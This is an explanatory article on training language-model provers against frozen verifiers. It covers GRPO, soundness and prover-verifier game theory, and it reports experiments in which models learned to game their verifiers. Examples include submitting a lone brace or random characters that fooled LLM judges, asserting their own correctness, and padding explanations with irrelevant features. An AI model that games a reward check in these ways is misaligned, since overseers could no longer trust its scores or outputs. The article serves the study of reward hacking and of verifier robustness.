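# Do provers trained against a fixed verifier learn the task or learn to exploit the verifier?

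## What does it mean to train a prover against a fixed verifier?

In machine learning, a prover is a model that learns to produce answers that a verifier will accept. The verifier scores those answers, and can be, for example, a short program that compares a number with an answer key or a second language model that reads the answer and judges it. The terms come from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a statement is true. Most open reasoning models are now trained with a version of this setup called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts math or programming problems and an automatic check turns each attempt into a reward.

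A verifier is fixed, or frozen, if it stays the same for as long as the prover trains against it. Developers usually write an answer checker or a set of tests once and then leave it unchanged. Reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human preferences, are usually fixed too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which the reward model receives no updates while the model it scores is learning. Freezing saves the work of updating the verifier and gives the prover a stable target. But the prover can then raise its score either by getting better at the task or by finding wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Such an answer is an exploit once the prover has learned to produce it, and researchers call the learning of exploits reward hacking.

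### The training loop

In each round of training, the prover receives a problem and samples several answers. The answers can differ because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The verifier scores every answer, often with just 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training algorithm then adjusts the prover's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The next round uses new problems and the updated prover.

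A widely used rule for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades each answer on a curve, against the other answers to the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, m the average reward in its group and s the standard deviation of the rewards in that group, then the answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an answer with a negative one. Suppose the prover writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight, that answer's advantage would have been +2.65, so an accepted answer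 gets a larger update when successes are rarer. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the prover learns nothing from the problem.

Two mechanisms limit how much the prover changes during training. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a small factor away from what it was when the prover wrote the answers. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the prover close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before training. In *DeepSeekMath*, the prover wrote 64 answers to each question drawn from a pool of about 144,000.

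The verifier affects this procedure only through the rewards rᵢ. If one of the two accepted answers in the example is wrong, it still gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct one. If one of the six rejected answers is right, the update still makes it less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

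### Fixed verifiers and their errors

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. The form these errors take depends on the verifier.

| Verifier | How it decides | A false positive | A false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
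| Rule-based answer checker | Extracts the final answer and compares it with a key | A checker with a loose numerical tolerance accepts an answer that is off by one when the key is a large number | The key is "3 hours" and the checker rejects "180 minutes" |
| Test suite | Runs a program on prepared inputs | The program passes the tests supplied and fails on inputs they omit | A defective test rejects a working program |
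| Proof checker | Confirms that each step of a formal proof follows | The proof is valid, but the formal statement does not express the intended problem | Someone has transcribed the problem into a formal statement that nobody can prove |
| Trained classifier or reward model | Applies patterns learned from labelled answers | A wrong answer has the surface form of a good one | A correct answer is unlike those in the training data |
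| Prompted judge | A language model reads the answer and gives a verdict | The judge approves an answer consisting of a single colon | The judge misreads a correct but unfamiliar derivation |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones on mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on one hard dataset they recognised only 78% of the correct answers. Language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison, on a standard set of mathematics problems, in which a rule checker made no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model made 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Both kinds of verifier have exceptions. For example, one trained reward model in the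 survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

What counts as correct depends on what the designer wants. A right number reached by bad reasoning is a success if only the final number matters, but a false positive if the reasoning must also be valid. The rates above all measure static accuracy, which means that researchers counted the verifier's mistakes on a set of answers collected in advance. During training, the prover's answers keep changing, so the verifier's error rate may change too.

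Complexity theory uses stricter terms that do not depend on any particular set of answers. A verifier is sound if no prover can make it accept a wrong answer, and complete if some prover can make it accept every right one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds a training game on these two ideas. It ties soundness to a false positive rate of zero whatever the prover sends, and completeness to being able to reach a false negative rate of zero.

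Completeness requires only that one suitable prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, and this difference matters a good deal for training. A checker that rejects "0.5" because its key holds "1/2" can still be complete, since a prover can learn to write fractions. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to add the formatting a checker checks for. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in a million has excellent static accuracy but is not sound, and a prover that learns to write that answer will be accepted every time.

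### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory has exact terms for what a learner does against an opponent that never changes, and a small game illustrates them. A prover either works at a problem and gives a correct answer, or bluffs and gives a wrong one. A verifier either checks the answer or accepts it unread. The prover gains 3 points if its answer is accepted and loses 1 for working. The verifier gains 3 points for a correct answer, loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, and loses 1 for checking.

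| | Verifier checks | Verifier accepts unread |
|---|---|---|
| Prover works | prover 2, verifier 2 | prover 2, verifier 3 |
| Prover bluffs | prover 0, verifier −1 | prover 3, verifier −3 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given strategy of the other player. If the verifier never checks, the best response is to bluff, which scores 3 points, compared with 2 for working. If the verifier checks a quarter of the time, bluffing is still better, averaging 2.25 points. If it checks half the time, bluffing averages only 1.5 points, so the best response is to work. Whether a prover that maximizes its score is honest therefore depends on the verifier it faces.

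In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here. If the prover always works, the verifier scores one point more by not checking, and if the verifier never checks, the prover bluffs. In the only equilibrium, both players randomize. The verifier checks one answer in three and the prover bluffs one time in three, so the prover averages 2 points and the verifier 1.

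The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much more a best response to it earns than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the value is a single number. The bluffing game is not zero-sum, but the prover's equilibrium score of 2 can stand in for the value. By that measure, a verifier's exploitability is 1 point if it never checks, 0.25 if it checks a quarter of the time, and 0 if it checks half the time.

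In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will play a best response. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) explains that a leader can always commit to its Nash strategy but can often do better. If the verifier in the example commits to checking slightly more than a third of answers, the prover's best response is to work every time, and the verifier averages about 2.67 points instead of 1. Without the commitment, this outcome would not be stable, because a verifier facing a prover that always works would have an incentive to stop checking.

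Freezing a verifier is a commitment of this kind: the designer moves first, and training then finds the prover's reply. A Stackelberg leader works out the reply before committing, but a designer can freeze a verifier without doing so, and may therefore commit to one with an unknown flaw.

Timbers and colleagues point out that once one player's strategy in a game is fixed, the other player in effect faces an environment with stable rules, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this idea to Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game liar's poker by playing against its own changing strategy. To measure Solly's weaknesses, the researchers froze it and trained new players only to beat the frozen version. A compact network was enough to do this. A language model in RLVR is in the position of those new players, with a checker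 in place of Solly.

Training finds only an approximate best response, because it can reinforce only answers the prover has sampled, it stops after a limited number of steps, and the KL penalty pulls the prover towards the starting model. Honest work also doesn't usually reduce the prover's payoff in RLVR, as it does in the table. The nearest equivalent is difficulty, since on a hard problem the prover may almost never sample a correct answer but easily sample an incorrect one that the verifier accepts.

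### Splitting a rise in the score

The training score is p, the probability that the verifier accepts the prover's answer. Let c be the probability that the answer is accepted and correct, and w the probability that it is accepted and wrong. Then p = c + w, and any change in p is the change in c plus the change in w. When the score rises during training, we can't tell from p alone how much of the rise is correct work and how much is accepted wrong work.

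Both c and w in this sum can rise during training. For example, a prover might start with 30% correct answers, 10% accepted wrong answers and 60% rejected answers, and end with 45%, 35% and 20%. Its score would double from 40% to 80%. It would be better at the task, but its accepted answers would be less reliable, because the share that are wrong would rise from 25% to 44%. Such a prover would have learned both to do the task and to exploit the verifier, so asking which of the two it learned would be a poor question.

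Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the balance tips. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Write q for the wrong share among accepted answers, so that c = p(1 − q). Correctness then falls while the score rises exactly when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted. In the paper's simulations of a simple one-step choice problem, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the share was 10%, score and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

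They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test problems, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the researchers planted the hint and first trained the model on examples of copying it, the result shows how large the gap between acceptance and correctness can be, but not how often such a gap occurs.

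A developer who watched only the score in that run would have thought it was a success. Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training logs more closely would not help in general. Two worlds can have the same prover, problems and verifier, but in one every accepted answer is correct and in the other some are wrong. The training update doesn't depend on correctness, so both worlds produce the same logs. A monitor that uses only those logs can't distinguish the two worlds without some information about correctness from another source.

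Experimenters therefore also record an oracle reward, a more trusted score that they never use to train the prover. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trains only on the reward from a language model judge and records the verdicts of a more reliable checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) pairs deliberately weakened verifiers with an exact one that scores every answer, so the gap between their scores is visible at each training step. Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as their oracle, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 answers collected beforehand. A language model oracle can also be wrong, which is a reason to give more weight to experiments where the exact answer is known.

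Even with an oracle, pooling accepted answers across problems can mislead. Suppose 10% of the accepted answers to one problem are wrong, and 50% of those to another. The verifier initially accepts 80% of answers to the first problem and 20% to the second, so 18% of all accepted answers are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems but leaves the wrong share on each unchanged, the overall share rises to 30%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, therefore compute the wrong share for each problem separately and then average these shares. They call the result the hack fraction.

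Li and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how training affects that fraction. On one account, the prover inherits it from the starting model, because the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of every accepted answer to a problem by the same factor, right or wrong, which leaves their proportions unchanged. On the other account, training amplifies the errors, and in several reported experiments wrong answers that were rare at the start became common by the end. Li and colleagues think the set-ups of the studies behind the two accounts differ too much to identify what decides the outcome.

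## Why would the best reply to a fixed verifier be an exploit?

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts one meaningless string of symbols on 60% of the training problems. A prover that can solve 20% of the problems scores 0.2 if it tries to solve them all and 0.6 if it always sends the string. Trying to solve them scores higher only if the prover can solve more than 60% of them.

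A prover that can tell which problems it can solve does better still by solving those and sending the string on the rest. If it solves 20% of the problems and the verifier accepts the string on 60% of the others, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Learning to solve one more problem still raises the expected number of accepted answers, but by 0.4 instead of 1, because the string already had a 60% chance of passing there.

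Training doesn't calculate best responses. It only makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but Li and colleagues derive a similar threshold for this process. Let V be the share of the prover's answers that the verifier accepts, and suppose that V is the same on every problem. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is its reward minus V. The string therefore has an advantage of 1 − V on problems where it passes and −V on problems where it fails. If it passes on a share u of the problems, its average advantage is

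u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So training makes the string more common while the prover's overall pass rate, V, is below u, and less common once V is above u. In the example, u is 0.6 and V starts at 0.2, so the string's average advantage starts at 0.4.

The averaging works because all problems share one set of parameters, so a failure on one problem makes the string less likely on the others too. The derivation also assumes that the prover is equally likely to write the string on every problem and that updates carry over equally between problems. Neither assumption held when Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on one-digit multiplication. Training began to amplify the shared wrong answer once it passed on about 27% of problems under GRPO, and on about 7% under plain gradient descent. The formula explains why a widely accepted exploit is more dangerous than a narrowly accepted one, but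 it doesn't predict the exact pass rate at which amplification begins.

### Ties between right and wrong answers

In the example, the exploit earns more reward than honest work because the prover can't solve most of the problems. But even if the prover could solve all of them, an honest answer would earn the same reward as the string wherever the string also passes, so the prover would have no incentive to prefer honest work there. Reward models are overoptimized for the same reason, and the score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall.

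When a problem has both a correct answer and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, both are best responses, and which one the prover learns depends on how easily training finds each. Gupta and Joshi write that a prover can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach an output that triggers it. A string that passes on most problems is easy to reach because the prover has to discover it only once. Correct answers differ from problem to problem, so the prover may need a general method to find them.

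Moya and colleagues identify two forces that shift the balance between right and wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. The first, hack bias, never favors correct answers. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so errors that are already common get a larger push. The second, correctness-to-hack leakage, can work in either direction. Suppose that correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that accepted wrong answers are longer still. An update that teaches the prover to write longer answers will then favor the wrong answers most. If the accepted wrong answers were instead very short, the same update would work against them, and this effect could outweigh the hack bias. An unsound verifier therefore makes an exploit possible, but training won't necessarily settle on one.

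### Which player should move first?

In these examples the verifier's rule is given. Anil and colleagues ask which rule a verifier would choose if it were also a player in a game, and find that the answer depends on the order in which the players choose.

In their game, each problem is a yes-or-no question x with a correct answer y. The prover sends a message z, and the verifier reads the question and the message and assigns a probability to each answer. The two players minimize these losses:

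verifier's loss = average of −log P(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log P(yes | x, z)

Here P is the probability that the verifier assigns. With logarithms to base 2, a player's loss is 0 if the verifier is certain of that player's target answer, 1 if it gives that answer a probability of one half, and infinite if it gives it a probability of 0. The verifier's target is the correct answer, while the prover's target is always "yes". They therefore cooperate on questions whose answer is yes and compete on questions whose answer is no. A prover in RLVR has much the same incentive, because it is rewarded when the verifier accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

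A strategy here is a full set of network weights, and the players can choose their strategies before or after seeing the question. That gives eight orders of play. For each, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound arrangement is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

| Order of play | Is every complete and sound arrangement an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
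|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
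| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy. It can then always say "yes" or always say "no", whichever is right for that question, and reach zero loss without learning to check anything.

The coordination problem arises when both players choose at the same time. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier gains nothing by reading them, so neither player can escape the problem alone.

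Flood-the-zone, named after a disinformation tactic, is the failure in which a prover that moves first makes its messages uninformative to lower its own loss. Anil and colleagues show this with a question whose answer is yes half the time. If the prover commits to messages that reveal the answer, the verifier will read them correctly and assign "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover instead commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is only 1.

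This result depends on the logarithm. A verifier that replies optimally will assign "yes" an average probability of one half whether or not the prover informs it, and the prover's logarithmic loss is higher when the probability varies around that average. If the prover's payoff were simply the probability of "yes", informing the verifier would not change its expected payoff, so it would still have no incentive to help.

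These failures disappear when the verifier moves first, provided that it does so before seeing the question. If the verifier commits to an unsound rule, a prover can get a "yes" on some question whose answer is no, and since the prover moves second, it will do so. If the rule is incomplete, then for some question whose answer is yes, no prover can convince the verifier. Either flaw gives the verifier a positive loss. A complete and sound rule gives it a loss of zero, because the prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier will therefore never choose a flawed rule if a complete and sound one is available.

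*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) prove versions of the same theorem for games that include both helpful and deceptive players.

The theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the verifier can find it. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that for many classification problems, no rule is both perfectly sound and perfectly complete if the prover's message has a limited size. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that equilibria and valid proof systems also no longer match once the verifier may randomize and make occasional errors.

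### What a frozen verifier has committed to

Freezing a verifier before training the prover is one of the two favorable orders of play, but the theorem applies only if the verifier uses the best possible rule. A sound verifier accepts only correct answers, so the prover can raise its score only by solving more problems. An unsound verifier accepts some wrong answers, and when the prover can't solve a problem, such an answer is a better reply than an honest failure.

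The verifier in the 60% example is complete but unsound. If its developer made it reject the string, the prover's best available score would fall from 0.68 to 0.2, but every later gain would have to come from solving more problems.

Developers usually train a learned verifier on answers from an existing prover, so the verifier is at best a good reply to that prover. Freezing the verifier and training a new prover against it reverses the order of play, because the new prover now responds to a fixed rule that suited the old one.

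Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how much harder it is to learn a verifier that withstands this reversal. Their simple verifier only has to be accurate on reasoning drawn from the same source as its training examples. If a developer chooses among N candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and wants an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, then

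(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

labelled examples are enough. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, that is about 1,840 examples.

Balcan and colleagues warn that such a verifier is not secure against adaptive use. A language model whose reasoning fails the check can change the faulty step and try again until a version passes. If each wrong attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one false positive. Training would also make the prover more likely to repeat whichever attempt had passed.

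Their stronger standard is a trustable verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty reasoning, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer can supply all of them, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of N. If each problem has many correct solutions and the developer can supply only one at random, the number can grow roughly in proportion to N. With a million candidates, the first case needs a few thousand examples, while the second can need on the order of a million. A verifier can therefore reach high accuracy on a fixed set of answers with far fewer examples than it would need to be sound.

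### Freezing the verifier as a test

Anil and colleagues also use freezing to test whether a trained verifier is sound. They train the prover and verifier together, then freeze the verifier and give the prover's side more resources. In one version, they continue to train the prover. In the other, they take the prover's message for a particular question and adjust it with L-BFGS, a numerical optimizer, to raise the verifier's score for "yes" as far as possible. These versions correspond to the two verifier-first orders of play, since the retrained prover commits to a general strategy while the optimized message is tailored to a known question.

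Freezing matters because a verifier that is still learning can adapt to whatever the prover tries. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner no longer faces a stable environment once the other player is learning too. When the verifier is frozen, further optimization gives the prover longer to search for a flaw that the verifier cannot correct.

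The researchers ran the test on two small tasks. In the Binary Erasure Channel task, the question is a single bit, and the prover's goal is to make the verifier output 1. The verifier receives only one of 16 tokens from the prover, not the bit itself. The prover cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1. It can send any other token in either case, so those tokens prove nothing about the bit. A sound verifier outputs 1 only when it receives token 1.

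For this task, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the sound arrangement when both players learn together and the verifier learns faster. When the prover leads, gradient descent ends with the prover sending only the tokens that prove nothing.

In the FindThePlus task, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue pixels contains one plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

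For comparison, the researchers trained a second verifier on each task with a cooperative prover, whose goal was always to make the verifier answer correctly. They then froze all four verifiers and attacked them with provers whose goal was always to make the verifier answer "yes".

| Task | Prover during training | Recall in both tests | "Precision" against retrained prover | "Precision" against optimized messages |
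|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Erasure Channel | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Binary Erasure Channel | Cooperative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | Cooperative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the verifier accepts. Anil and colleagues call their other measure precision in some places and specificity in others, but only specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, fits the numbers. Precision, the share of accepted cases that are truly "yes", can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true "yes". The verifiers trained with a cooperative prover had a false positive rate of 100% under attack, while those trained with an adversarial prover had a rate of at most 1%.

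The successful results are best cases. On the Binary Erasure Channel task, the researchers trained until the frozen verifier reached perfect scores, so the scores show that training can produce a sound verifier, but not how reliably. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

### Why accuracy during training is not enough

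The cooperative verifiers failed because a verifier can be accurate without checking anything. Anil and colleagues attribute this to a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the correct answer. On the Binary Erasure Channel task, a cooperative prover could send token 7 for a 1 and token 9 for a 0. The verifier would then be right every time, although neither token proves anything. A prover trained to get a "yes" could send token 7 every time, whatever the correct answer was.

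Wäldchen and colleagues give a more visual example, in which a verifier sees a small part of an image and must classify the whole image as a boat or an island. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of image, but a cooperative prover can show sea for every boat and sky for every island. The verifier will learn this code and classify every image correctly. A hostile prover can then show the verifier the sky above a boat, and the verifier will answer "island". If the verifier trains against both provers, it learns to answer "don't know" when it sees sea or sky, and the cooperative prover has to switch to showing parts of the boat.

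A verifier's accuracy during training therefore depends on the prover's current habits as well as on the verifier's rule. The frozen test removes this dependence because the prover can abandon its habits while the verifier stays fixed. Passing the test doesn't prove that the verifier is sound, however. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept wrong proofs that their optimizers failed to find.

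That possibility is a much larger concern for language models than for these tasks. With 16 tokens, a researcher could check every possible message by hand, which is impossible for a page of text. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which pairs a language model prover with a language model verifier, offers no formal guarantee of soundness or completeness, on the grounds that frozen language models don't satisfy the complexity assumptions behind the classical guarantees. Both small tasks also have a perfect verification rule by design, but there may be no such rule to learn for an essay or a research plan.

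The tasks also leave out the trade-off in the 60% example, because the prover never has to choose between a correct answer that is hard to find and a wrong one that is easy to find. When the correct answer is yes, the prover can easily send a valid proof, and when it is no, the prover could succeed only by deception. The experiments can therefore show whether a verifier is sound, but not which kind of answer a prover would learn first if the verifier were unsound.

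## What happens when language models are trained against a frozen checker?

Researchers have trained language models against several kinds of frozen verifier, using an oracle reward to find out whether the accepted answers were correct.

### Math problems with an answer key

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on math problems with known answers. In each iteration of GRPO, the prover wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. They used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the prover from drifting away from the starting model.

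Their baseline verifier was a rule-based checker. To recover the correct answers it rejects, they built hybrid verifiers, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. A wrong answer that the rules rejected therefore still earns the full reward if the language model accepts it.

The first language model they used for this was a general-purpose reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned a copy of it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall, the share of correct answers accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

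During training, the fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 iterations. The verifier's reward then jumped, while the oracle reward fell steeply towards the end of the run and the prover's benchmark accuracy collapsed. Most exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. On one problem, the correct answer was 0.3, but the prover submitted a single symbol. The verifier's written reasoning treated the symbol as a set containing 0.3 and judged that set equivalent to the number.

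The table compares this run with the others. The attack column gives the average success rate of 13 kinds of worthless answer that the researchers wrote themselves and tried on each verifier separately.

| Second-opinion model | Precision | Recall | Attack success | Prover's benchmark average | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| General-purpose, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | 57.3% | No |
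| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | 55.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | 57.0% | No |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | AIME 2024 only | No |

Before training, the prover averaged 41.0% across six sets of math problems. After training, its average was 2.3 points higher with the general-purpose model than with rules alone, and 0.6 points higher with the fine-tuned model. These gains come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the collapse at the end of the run in which the prover exploited its verifier.

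Huang and colleagues saw the same failure on two other datasets. On a harder set of math problems, the fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from the oracle at about step 400, and the prover reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with rules alone. On general science questions, the divergence began after about 200 steps. That prover scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, which was no better than its 36.4% before training. Training with rules alone had raised the score to 41.4%.

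Some of the exploits may also have fooled the oracle, GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled GPT-4o 14.6% of the time on average. Such errors would inflate the oracle reward during exploitation, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

### Why were generative verifiers easier to fool?

Three of the language models in the table are generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. xVerify is discriminative and gives its verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues trained a prover against xVerify, the training reward and the oracle reward differed by less than 0.004 at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550. The prover's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7%. The best of the other runs on the same training data reached 20.4%.

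The researchers give two reasons for the difference. First, an answer can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes. For example, an answer that contains no mathematics, only a statement that it is correct, may lead the verifier to write an argument that agrees. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of answers that contained official-sounding statements of their own correctness, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning, while xVerify accepted 0.2%. Second, a discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text, whereas a generative verifier learns to produce whole passages and may pick up stylistic cues.

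The paper does not test either explanation separately, and xVerify also came from different developers with different training data. Size does not explain its resistance, because a version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1% of the attacks. Some generative verifiers also resisted most attacks. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general-purpose model, accepted 1.2%, while a version of the same size specialized for mathematics accepted 12.0%.

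It is also unclear why the prover exploited the fine-tuned verifier and not the general-purpose one. The two accepted meaningless symbols at similar rates, 29.5% and 23.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their prover was too weak to exploit the general-purpose verifier, but the same starting model discovered the brace when it trained against the fine-tuned one. The two verifiers also received different prompts, since only the fine-tuned one saw the original question. The paper reports only one run for each, so the difference could be due to chance.

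### Explanations with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids an imperfect oracle by using a task in which a program can compute the correct score of every answer. The task concerns access policies, which are lists of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each decision depends on up to ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute a policy's decision on every one.

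The prover, a model with 4 billion parameters, receives a request, the policy and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A good explanation cites only the features that caused the decision, and all of them. To identify those features, the program looks for minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features' values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

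The exact reward combines two measures. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Near the end of one run, the prover explained a blocked email by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. The explanation had a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so its exact reward was 0.55.

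The researchers first trained the prover on example explanations, after which it earned an exact reward of 0.731 on policies it had not seen. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning against the exact reward and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. Two values for one verifier in the table come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Its defect | Final true reward | Outcome |
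|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0.838, 0.905 | Real improvement |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | Saturation |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature's citation status 5% of the time | 0.821 | Dilution |
| 15% noise | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
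| 30% noise | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | No clear harm |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Language model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 | No clear harm |

Padding is the clearest case of exploitation. The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so a list of every feature always passes. This verifier gave the email explanation above a perfect score. In the first run, its reported reward reached 0.940 on the held-out policies while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward for the same 150 steps raised the true reward to a mean of 0.871. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The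 explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only for longer answers would have missed the exploit.

The prompt already contains the decision, so the prover could state it correctly almost every time, and the outcome-only verifier's reward soon saturated, with every explanation getting the maximum score. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal rewards, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began.

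Noise in the verifier weakens the training signal. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts the verdict on about 80% of explanations. The prover still learned at 5% noise, but ended below its starting point at 15% and 30%. The noisy verifiers also scored the explanations too low, so their scores did not overstate the prover's success.

The verifiers in the last three rows often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a verifier that underrates every explanation by the same amount produces the same updates as an accurate one. By the end of training, the outdated policy was scoring explanations 0.31 and 0.38 too low in its two runs, but this did not clearly harm the prover. The language model judge initially scored explanations too high, giving an average of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731. The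 researchers had informally expected the prover to exploit it, but by the end of training that prover performed as well as the ones trained on the exact reward.

### Predicting the damage, and what did not replicate

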